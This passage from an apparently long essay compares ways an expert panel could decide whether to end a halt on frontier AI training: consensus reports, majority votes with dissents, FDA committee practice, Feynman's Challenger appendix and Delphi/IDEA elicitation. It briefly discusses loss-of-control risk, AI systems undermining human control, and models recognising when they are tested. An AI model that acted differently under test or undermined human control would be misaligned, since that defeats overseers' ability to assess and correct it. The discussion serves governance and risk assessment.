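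The text also leaves out the sceptics' reasons for doubt, along with the concerned members' high estimates. The panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, among them jobs, the environment and the use of AI to engineer pandemics. Loss of control isn't on the list. The areas listed are only examples, but a reader could easily conclude that experts agree about how serious that danger is.

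Bengio, Clare and colleagues handle the same subject better. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They state at the start of the section that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. They attribute the disagreement to different views on whether AI will become able to undermine human control, whether it will tend to use that ability, and whether people will deploy it where it has the opportunity.

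This is much more useful to a panel than a plain "may", because it shows which questions to investigate. The senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who are much more sceptical of such warnings. But the section on loss of control contains no probabilities and no indication of how many experts hold each view, so "some" could mean a handful or half the field. Bengio writes in his foreword that the 2026 edition uses new forecasts to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes, so this section could have included probabilities too.

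The two reports are not independent, so a government that finds the same judgement in both shouldn't count it twice. Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other, with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly.

The provision for noting dissent has had little effect so far. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the first edition, had a 32-member advisory panel, and only one member used the option. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland objected that the tone was too negative and could leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on human rights and the effects on society. The main text acknowledged that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst risks were,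 so most members may have felt that it already covered their views. They may also have thought that a note in an appendix would have too little influence to be worth the trouble. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no section of differing views, although the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page updated in July 2025, still describes the option.

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. In 2024 it had a nominee from the Department of Commerce on the advisory panel, but it is not on the 2026 list of countries. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon still contributed, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all supplied reviewers. A resumption panel could also fail to win US support, and this would matter more there, because a verdict has little force if the country with most of the world's AI computing power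 ignores it.

A consensus text can also go out of date while people are still negotiating it. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, tasks become three to eight times longer in a year, roughly how long the 2026 safety report took from planning to publication. Ten months ago, Bengio and colleagues judged in that report that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents still failed at longer tasks. The UN panel's first report shows that a large group can work faster, but its members had less time to settle their differences.

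### How the climate panel left out the ice sheets

The AI reports are too recent for anyone to know what harm their vagueness will do, but the IPCC's fourth assessment dates from 2007. Its summary gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise by 2100. The range included the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the slow response of the ice sheets, but not the possibility that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would start to flow into the sea much faster.

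Scientists had good reason to worry about this. In early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf no longer held them back. The ice-sheet models of the time captured neither process. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres.

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007; long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the search for agreement had focused policymakers on expected outcomes when they also needed to understand the extremes. The previous assessment had given a higher upper limit for 2100, and its summary had estimated what West Antarctica might add in later centuries. The 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica. The published uncertainty therefore shrank just as scientists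 were finding out that their models lacked something important.

Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the omission reflected a lack of consensus. Oppenheimer later studied the question with Jessica O'Reilly and Naomi Oreskes. They used interviews and IPCC documents to trace how an earlier consensus on West Antarctica broke down before the 2007 report, according to their abstract, reproduced in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. Their findings fit the earlier complaint, but the two are not fully independent because Oppenheimer worked on both.

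Susan Solomon and colleagues defended the IPCC in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), calling the criticism misleading because the summary did warn in words that the ice sheets might contribute more. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that a warning in the text doesn't make up for a range printed in a prominent table. Both sides described the document correctly, but the critics had the better argument about its effect, because an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs a number, and the only number for 2100 in that table left out the most dangerous process.

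Other experts soon published higher figures. In March 2010, RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, listed four broad assessments and six research papers that concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. The bloggers knew of one notable exception, a paper whose authors withdrew it after the bloggers found numerical errors. The top of the official range was thus well below what many specialists considered possible, although it is too early to know whether the rise by 2100 will exceed 59 cm.

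The critics had pointed out in 2007 that the IPCC could have asked specialists for their probabilities when the models failed. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published such an exercise for the ice sheets in 2019. In its 2021 report, the IPCC showed its main projections of sea-level rise and, separately, a much higher rise that it had low confidence in but could not rule out. Its members could sign this without agreeing on how likely the higher rise was. This was a clear improvement on the report from 14 years earlier, which had left the ice sheets' rapid changes out of its range.

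Oppenheimer and colleagues also give an older example. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Most of them had dismissed other kinds of reaction, which turned out to be the main cause of the ozone hole that researchers reported over Antarctica in 1985. Assessments had generally played down this gap in the models until the hole appeared. Critics naturally choose cases in which a consensus understated the danger, so two examples can't show that it always does. Leaving out a disputed process can also make an estimate too high. Many models of the cost of cutting emissions ignore that technology improves in response to policy, which tends to make the cuts look more expensive than they would be.

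The example panel could easily repeat the mistake of 2007. Suppose all 21 members accept that terrorists might misuse the new models and put the added risk at 0.01%. The eight concerned members add 4.99% for loss of control, while the sceptics add nothing. If the report gives a figure only for the path that everyone accepts, its only number will be 0.01%, which is the sceptics' total estimate. A sentence under the table will say that the panel couldn't agree on the risk from loss of control. Nothing in the report would be false, but the government would see a number 50 times smaller than its tolerance and might well approve.

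### The case for consensus

Consensus reports still have advantages, the greatest of which is legitimacy. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) argues from the experience of climate change that a shared scientific picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action. A government finds it harder to dismiss a text as foreign propaganda when its own nominee has reviewed the drafts. Legitimacy matters a great deal for a halt, which works only if countries that distrust one another all comply.

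Oppenheimer and colleagues, who criticize the IPCC, credit its first assessment with helping to start the negotiations for the UN climate convention, and its second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. They argue that governments needed consensus less by 2007 because climate science had already established its credibility. Research on AI catastrophe has not done so, and their argument therefore allows for a consensus report on AI, at least as a first step.

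Governments that disagree about the verdict can also use such a report as common evidence. The UN panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without a shared report, these countries would depend on what the developers or the two leading AI powers told them. A consensus report can establish that AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, or that no known method guarantees that an agent will follow its instructions. The example panel's members could accept both points and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of 500.

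Consensus also limits extreme members' influence over the report's content. If one of the example panel's eight concerned members raised their estimate from 5% to 90%, the plain average would rise from about 1.9% to 6%. In a negotiated text, that member would have to persuade 20 colleagues to change the number. But under strict unanimity, any one member can veto the whole report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a two-thirds vote as a fallback for the UN panel.

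A more basic objection is that consensus reports hide legitimate disagreement. *Scientific consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC's methods, cites philosophers who make this argument. People trust a consensus because they assume that the experts reached the same conclusion separately. If the experts bargained over the wording instead, their agreement is much weaker evidence. IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* describes how the IPCC's authors sometimes drop hotly debated items to get their main points across. That may be acceptable in a text meant to establish that a problem exists, but the example panel has to decide on the very item such authors would drop.

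### "Broad scientific consensus" as a condition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it to go ahead.

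At present the result of the test is clear, because nobody could claim a broad consensus that superintelligence would be safe. The UN panel reports that reliable methods of control are lacking, and Bengio and colleagues call alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend, an open scientific problem. The test will become difficult to apply when the evidence improves and some of the experts change their minds.

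Someone would then have to decide what share of experts makes a consensus broad and what level of risk counts as "safe", because the word "consensus" specifies neither. In the example panel, 13 of 21 members (62%) put the added risk below the tolerance. That is a simple majority, but it is one member short of two-thirds and six short of the 19 that a 90% rule would require.

The choice of experts matters as much. Fewer than two-thirds of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues would have called advanced AI safe, even if "safe" meant a risk below 10%, which is 20 times the example panel's tolerance. But they were judging AI in general, and might judge a particular system with tested safeguards differently. A panel of economists or safety researchers might also answer differently.

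The statement is a public appeal, and its drafters may have left the condition vague so that more people would sign. A law or treaty would need a firmer condition. It could require, for example, that 90% of a panel appointed in advance estimate that the added risk is below a published tolerance, with each member answering alone. That condition could be checked, but it would also let three members of a panel of 21 keep the ban in place indefinitely. Supporters of the ban may see this as an advantage, but opponents would object to it.

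### What the example panel could sign

If the example panel chose to write a consensus report, its members could agree on a definition of catastrophe, a review of the evidence on the new models, and an assessment of which safeguards had passed which tests. They could also agree on an accurate count of their own estimates and a list of the tolerances at which all of them would approve or all would refuse. Such a report would be more informative about catastrophe than either of the international AI reports.

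But the panel members could not agree on a verdict. Thirteen would approve resuming at the government's risk tolerance and eight would refuse, so the halt would continue by default unless the panel found another proposal that every member supported.

The panel might reach consensus by dividing the programme into stages. Suppose a first, smaller training run carries a twentieth of the total added risk. The eight concerned members would then put its risk at 0.25%, below the 0.5% tolerance, and everyone else's estimate would be far lower. All 21 members could sign an approval of only that stage. The concerned members should insist that the tolerance covers all the stages together, since small risks accumulate. On their estimates, two such stages would use up the tolerance, and they would refuse a third unless the results of the first two had changed their minds.

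## Majority votes with published dissents

A majority vote can give the example panel a verdict even though its 21 members can't agree on one. The chair asks a yes-or-no question, every member answers, and the majority's answer becomes the verdict. Members on the losing side can then publish a dissent explaining why they think the others are wrong.

At the government's tolerance of 0.5%, the panel votes 13 to 8 to resume training. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the four members in the middle, who estimate 0.2%, would vote against resuming, and the panel would refuse by 12 votes to 9.

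### What a vote leaves out

A yes-or-no vote does not record the size of each estimate. If the eight concerned members raised their estimates from 5% to 90%, or lowered them to 0.6%, the result would still be 13 to 8, although the approval would be much easier to defend at 0.6%. With a fixed limit, a simple majority approves whenever the median estimate is below it. The median of 21 estimates is the 11th lowest, here 0.2%.

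One advantage of majority voting is that members gain nothing by exaggerating. A member who believes the risk is 1% votes no, and claiming to believe 50% would still give them only one vote. If the panel averaged its members' estimates instead, one extreme estimate could shift the result a long way.

A vote can also mix members' estimates with their personal tolerances for risk. If the chair asks "Should training resume?" and the four middle members would accept an added risk of no more than 0.1%, the panel refuses, even though the government has set the tolerance at 0.5%. The chair should therefore ask "Is the added risk below 0.5%?"

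The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has committees of outside experts vote on difficult drug applications, and it takes similar care over wording. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends a simple question that doesn't lead the voters. The chair should clear up any doubt about the question's meaning before the vote, and nobody should discuss its meaning during the vote.

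### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting, now called the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a question has a right answer, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and the voters make their mistakes independently. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

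If each of 21 members independently has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that a majority is right is about 83%. With 101 members, it is about 98%. The 21-member figure is the sum of C(21, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(21 − k) for every k from 11 to 21, where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 21.

The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment when members are wrong more often than right. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a 21-member panel is right about 17% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. Nobody knows whether experts on AI catastrophe are right more or less than half the time, because none of them has a record of right and wrong answers on the subject.

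Independence is just as doubtful. AI researchers read the same papers, often trained in the same few departments, and depend on the same developers for much of their evidence. Suppose the 21 members form three blocs of seven, and members of the same bloc always vote the same way. The panel then has only three independent opinions, and its majority is right 65% of the time, only slightly better than a single member.

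Good shared evidence can do similar damage. If a developer's safety report is right 70% of the time and each member's own judgement is right 60% of the time, a member who simply follows the report will be right more often. But if all 21 members follow it, the panel will be right only 70% of the time, compared with 83% if they all ignored it. Ideally, members would combine the report with what they already know, but a yes-or-no vote doesn't show whether they did.

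### When a simple majority is too little

The jury theorem treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The economists Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan (1997) worked out the best voting rule for a committee when one kind is worse. In general, the committee should require more than a simple majority for the choice that would do more harm if wrong. It should also give more weight to members who are more often right.

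In a simplified version of the example panel's decision, suppose the true added risk is either 0.01% or 5%, and the two seem equally likely before the vote. As before, the benefit of a successful resumption (B) is 1 and the loss from a catastrophe (L) is 199. Resuming is then worth 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 199, or about 0.98, if the risk is 0.01%, and 0.95 − 0.05 × 199, or −9, if it is 5%. A wrong approval is therefore about 9.2 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the panel should approve only if the odds in favour of the lower risk are better than 9.2 to 1.

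If each member picks the right figure 60% of the time, independently of the others, every vote for the lower risk multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every vote for the higher risk divides them by 1.5. A vote of 13 to 8 has a margin of five, which gives odds of 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1. That isn't enough, but a vote of 14 to 7 gives 1.5^7, or about 17 to 1, which is enough. With these numbers, the best rule happens to be a two-thirds majority. If the members were right 70% of the time, 12 votes would be enough.

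But if the members thought in three blocs, even a unanimous vote would give odds of only 1.5^3, or about 3.4 to 1. The panel should then keep the halt regardless of the vote, and it would need better evidence or different members to justify approval.

The calculation assumes that members vote for whichever figure they think more likely, but the example panel's members compare their estimates with a tolerance that already allows for how bad a catastrophe would be. A member torn between 0.01% and 5% must be more than 90% sure of the lower figure before their overall estimate falls below the 0.5% tolerance. Requiring two-thirds of the votes as well would count the same caution twice, just as a heavy burden of proof would. The government should put the caution either in the question or in the size of the majority.

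A better reason for a two-thirds rule is stability. One member can reverse an 11 to 10 verdict by changing sides, but after a 14 to 7 vote, four members would have to switch to create a majority against the result. A government that has just let companies spend billions on a training run will not want to stop it again because one expert changed their mind. The drawback is that the example panel's 13 votes fall one short of the 14 needed, so the halt continues by default.

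The effect of a two-thirds rule also depends on which side needs the votes. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that a committee of independent experts should write the panel's annual report and a council of 40 governments should approve it, by a two-thirds vote if they couldn't reach consensus. Changing any of the experts' wording would also take two-thirds, or 27 votes, so 14 governments could protect a passage that the other 26 disliked. Any government could add a dissenting footnote. The expert committee would have to reach consensus on the annual report, but it could approve its working groups' reports by a two-thirds vote.

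### One member's power to release or block

Some rules let a single member decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this goes wrong even when all the members are well-meaning. In their model, any one of several people can take an action on behalf of the group. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

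Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. If any one of four people can act, the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with 21 people it is 97%. The most optimistic person decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. Under majority rule, 21 people would make the same mistake only about 0.01% of the time if their errors were independent.

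The same arithmetic applies to a veto. If any one of the 21 can block an action whose true value is +1, somebody will block it 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that some of these vetoes reflect national interests, but say others may come from a different view of the common good.

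For the example panel, each voting rule amounts to picking one estimate from the list and comparing it with the tolerance:

| Votes needed to resume | Estimate that decides | Verdict at a tolerance of 0.1% | Verdict at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest (0.01%) | Resume | Resume |
| 11 | 11th lowest (0.2%) | Keep the halt | Resume |
| 14 | 14th lowest (5%) | Keep the halt | Keep the halt |
| 21 | Highest (5%) | Keep the halt | Keep the halt |

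If the panel had to choose between the first rule and the last, the last would be safer, because the panel can reconsider a mistaken refusal a year later but cannot undo a catastrophe. But a veto gives complete control to any member who is stubborn or who takes orders from a government that wants to stall.

A member who does have the power to act alone can correct for it. An optimist who can release alone changes the outcome only if everyone else is more pessimistic, so the optimist should ask what the others' reluctance implies about the evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the size of this correction in a case where the true value is uncertain and as likely to be good as bad. If four people can each act alone, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1, while a sole decision-maker could act on any estimate above 0. Someone with a veto should be equally reluctant to use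 it.

The unilateralist's curse is also a reason to have a panel. If any developer could end the halt on its own judgement, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk would decide for everyone.

### Voting on the reasons

Governments usually want reasons as well as a verdict, but a panel that votes on each reason separately can endorse a set of reasons that no member fully accepts. Suppose the panel agrees that resuming is safe only if three conditions all hold: tests can detect a dangerous model, security measures can stop thieves from copying it, and the developer can shut it down. Seven members doubt only the tests, another seven doubt only the security, and the remaining seven doubt only the shutdown. Each condition then passes by 14 votes to 7, although no member accepts all three.

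| Members | Tests work | Security holds | Shutdown works | All three hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who doubt the tests | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seven who doubt the security | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Seven who doubt the shutdown | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Votes in favour | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

If the panel votes on each condition, all three pass by 14 to 7 and training resumes. If it votes on whether all three hold, it refuses by 21 to 0. A chair who wants training to resume can therefore get that result by holding a separate vote on each condition, even though every member opposes it.

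The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no simple change to the voting rule removes the problem. They proved that a procedure will sometimes produce an incomplete or contradictory set of group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of opinions a member might hold, treats all members equally, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. Requiring a larger majority helps only in some cases. If each condition needed 15 votes, all three would fail here. But if there were seven conditions and a different three members doubted each one, every condition would pass by 18 to 3 even though no member accepted all seven.

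Probabilities show where the separate votes go wrong. Suppose each member gives a 95% chance to each of the two conditions they accept and 40% to the one they doubt, and the three are independent. Each member then sees a 36% chance that all three hold (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4). The panel's average for each condition is about 77%, and multiplying the three averages gives 45%. Both figures are too low to justify resuming training. The separate votes still lead to approval because each one counts a 77% chance as a yes.

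The panel should therefore decide by the vote on the overall question, and it should adopt that rule before anyone knows how the members lean. It can still publish the votes on the separate conditions. A developer that saw only a refusal by 21 to 0 would think its case was hopeless. With the separate votes, it could see that each of its three safeguards had failed to convince seven members.

### What happened when drug committees changed how they vote

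The FDA's committees provide the best evidence on how experts behave when they vote. The agency typically calls on one when the data on a new drug or medical device are hard to interpret. The members usually spend a day on the evidence and then vote, and the FDA makes the final decision. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons as they went. Since then they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and explained their votes afterwards.

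Voting aloud in turn put pressure on whoever went first and let later members copy earlier votes. When the chair of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx called on Dr Katona first, Dr Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied 10,466 votes from 1996 to 2014 and found that 48% of questions were decided unanimously when members voted in turn, compared with 29% when they voted at the same time.

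Members may agree because the evidence is clear or because they imitate each other, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate the two. They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that when members voted one after another, about 9% of votes went against the member's own assessment because of those earlier votes. On a panel of 21, that is about two votes. If two members switched to resuming, the example panel's 13 to 8 vote would become 15 to 6, enough for a two-thirds majority.

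They also found that temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be influenced (55% compared with 38%). Every member of an AI panel would be new to it at first. In their simulations, voting in turn did especially badly when members' own information was poor, as it is for AI catastrophe.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* leaves out what members say to one another before they vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of the transcripts of 563 FDA meetings between 1999 and 2016, suggests that the discussion changed too. Members who could no longer hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own had more reason to question them beforehand. After the switch, they directed more of their questions at one another, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of subjects. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous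 votes, so imitation may explain less of that fall than Newham and Midjord's model implies.

The recommendations may also have improved. Under the old system, 6 of the 70 drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA then approved later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. The difference was clearer among drugs first approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The agency later added one to 14 of 43 drugs from the earlier period and 6 of 68 from the later one, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the newer drugs' shorter time on sale. The committees recommended 67% of new drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

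But every committee switched to simultaneous voting on the same date, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. The researchers also could not count good drugs that the committees had wrongly rejected. The case for simultaneous voting is still strong because it takes almost no extra effort.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every influence on the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005 at which the members disagreed. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. This is odd if people mainly follow the majority, since late speakers have the most opportunity to do so. Whatever the reason, a panel on AI risk could draw lots for the speaking order so that the same people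 don't always speak last.

FDA committee votes are simultaneous but not secret. The agency publishes each member's name and vote so that the public knows which expert holds which opinion. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, link this openness to the suspicion that experts collude with drug companies. An AI panel would face the same suspicion, because many experts on frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

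*Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* describes a drawback of named votes. Members may care about having voted for the right option as well as about the committee's decision. In a large committee, one vote rarely changes the result, so a member may vote to protect their own conscience or reputation. On a 21-member panel where the other 20 each vote by coin toss, a member has only about an 18% chance of casting the deciding vote. An expert who voted to continue a halt that turned out to be unnecessary would be blamed far less than one who voted to lift a halt before a catastrophe. Named votes therefore probably push a panel towards refusal, though nobody has measured this for AI.

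Good procedure can't make up for weak evidence. In July 2026, an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, although there was little solid evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The vote alone shows that most of the panel said yes, but not how little evidence they had.

### What dissents achieve

Governments seem freer to disagree with a panel when its vote is split. In the transcript study, the FDA followed 97% of its committees' unanimous recommendations but only 82% of majority ones. Unanimous cases may just be easier, but a government that receives a 13 to 8 verdict has an obvious reason to ask what worries the eight. A good dissent explains their concerns and includes the numbers that the vote left out.

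The most famous example is the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report on the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost with its crew of seven in January 1986. Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss. In the appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he described estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA managers gave the lower ones. This gap of three orders of magnitude is slightly wider than the example panel's.

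Feynman tested both figures against experience. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that with special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100. He also looked at the shuttle's main engines, which had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. He estimated the failure rate for the whole shuttle at around 1 in 100.

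Later flights supported Feynman's estimate. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, which is about 1 in 68. Feynman made his estimate after the Challenger accident, so the fair test is the 110 flights that followed. The chance of losing at least one of those was about 0.1% if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right, and 67% if Feynman's 1 in 100 was. The one loss is strong evidence against 1 in 100,000, though it can't distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 200.

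The disagreement had stayed hidden partly because nobody asked for numbers. Feynman (1987) recalled asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, and the manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, the manager said he was 100% confident, which astonished the engineers. He then settled on a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

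Feynman had to fight to get the appendix published. By his account, the commission's executive officer told him everyone had seen his report when none of the other members had, and later crossed out whole sections. The chairman also wanted to add a recommendation that the government keep supporting NASA. When Feynman objected, the chairman said the others had outvoted him, although they had held no meeting. Feynman telephoned three of them, and two had no idea what he was talking about. He then asked the commission to remove his signature from the main report unless it dropped the recommendation and printed his appendix unaltered. In the end the commission published the appendix and softened the recommendation into a closing thought, and Feynman signed.

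His threat worked because he was a Nobel laureate whom reporters were already calling. A less famous member might have lost. A panel's rules should therefore guarantee every member the right to publish a dissent of a certain length in the same volume as the verdict, without edits by the majority.

People remember Feynman's appendix because he turned out to be right, but that doesn't mean dissenters usually are. In 2001 the British government set up the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) to study radioactive material that people swallow or breathe in. Michael Meacher, then environment minister, wanted it to deal with sharp disagreements about the evidence, and Nuclear Monitor (2004) reports that its members included both people from the nuclear industry and its critics. Like the example panel, it faced estimates that were orders of magnitude apart.

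In October 2004, the CERRIE committee concluded that the danger might be up to ten times as great as experts had thought, according to Resilience's *Nuclear plant radiation may be 10 times previous estimates* (2004). A month earlier, two committee members had published a minority report with far higher figures, *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* (Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, 2004). Meacher, who wrote the foreword, was deeply disappointed that the minority report had proved necessary. The Low Level Radiation Campaign's *Minority Report of CERRIE* puts the underestimate at 100 to 1,000 times. The campaign, which Bramhall represented on the committee, also says that government lawyers used last-minute intimidation to keep its views out of the main report, though this is one side's account.

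The official bodies sided with the majority. A minister told the UK Parliament that the committee's parent body had endorsed the main report on the day it appeared. Britain's Health Protection Agency later wrote that the data did not support claims that experts had grossly underestimated such risks. The agency was not a neutral judge, because it had helped develop the standards that the dissenters were attacking. But the dissenters have no later event like the loss of Columbia to support their figures.

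Separate publication made the dispute harder for outsiders to follow, because they had two documents from what looked like one committee and had to work out for themselves where the two sides disagreed. The parent committee, COMARE (2004), pointed out that it helps to quantify a scientific disagreement, because scientists can then usually work out what research might narrow it. A dissent in the same volume could quantify the disagreement by going through the majority's calculation and marking each step where the dissenters would use a different figure.

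Publishing only the eight members' dissent would leave out half of the useful information from the example panel. Four of the 13 members who vote to resume think the risk is 20 times as high as the other nine do. If a new test result led those four to triple their estimates to 0.6%, they would be above the tolerance, and the vote would become 12 to 9 against resuming. The government would want to know this before it let a training run of many months begin, so all 21 members should publish a number and their reasons alongside their votes.

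## Anonymous estimates in rounds: the Delphi and IDEA procedures

In the Delphi and IDEA procedures, each panel member gives a number privately, compares answers and reasons with the others, and then answers privately again. Answering aloud in turn would invite the copying seen on the FDA's committees. Collecting private answers only once would prevent copying, but members couldn't learn from each other, and one who misread the question would never find out.

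### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s for questions that lack hard data. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The experts read the same briefing, and each sends a facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the answers agree, where they differ and what the outliers argue. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

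Anonymity is meant to weaken the influence of status. A young researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one across a table, but can easily reject an unsigned argument. Anonymity also lets the famous researcher back down without embarrassment. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident people seem to be no more accurate on average, so the panel loses little by hiding how confident its members sound. But a panel on AI risk could not keep its members fully anonymous, because many of them have given their estimates to newspapers and colleagues would recognise their arguments.

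The written reasons help resolve disagreements that come from misunderstanding. If one member counted only deaths from rogue AI and another counted deaths from every cause, they will see this in each other's reasons and can answer the same question in the next round.

### IDEA and its four questions

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a shorter version of Delphi, with two rounds of private estimates and a discussion between them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how they used it for AI.

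In the first step, each expert studies the evidence alone and answers four questions about every quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The questions are meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and add only a little on either side, so their range is too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes them look for reasons why the value could be very low or very high. The fourth question lets them say how much they trust their range, which is easier than producing a range to fit a confidence level someone else has chosen.

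The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them, and the facilitator steers the conversation towards the largest differences. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think critically. Talking brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi avoids, so the second estimates are private again. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds for this reason. Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. The formula can treat everyone equally or give more weight to experts with better records.

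Asking for a "best guess" can mislead a panel that deals in small probabilities. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that experts tend to report the value they find most likely, which can differ from the average of all the values they consider possible. Suppose a member is 80% sure that the added risk is 0.2% but gives a 20% chance to its being 4%. The most likely value, 0.2%, is well below the tolerance of 0.5%, but the average is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.96%, almost twice the tolerance. The average is the right number to compare with the tolerance, so the panel should ask for it directly or calculate it from the member's other answers.

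### Do the procedures work?

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on questions whose answers would soon be known. They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight random groups and asked them to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles and the number of days with water above 28°C. The groups' pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones. The second round improved both individual and group answers, though some of that gain may have come from looking at each question twice.

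Evidence from other fields gives IDEA some support. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has helped people predict accurately which research findings other scientists can replicate, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that it did well in early comparisons with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. But much of this evidence comes from researchers who helped to develop IDEA, and it concerns fairly ordinary events. Someone who forecasts turtle strandings well may still be unable to tell whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20.

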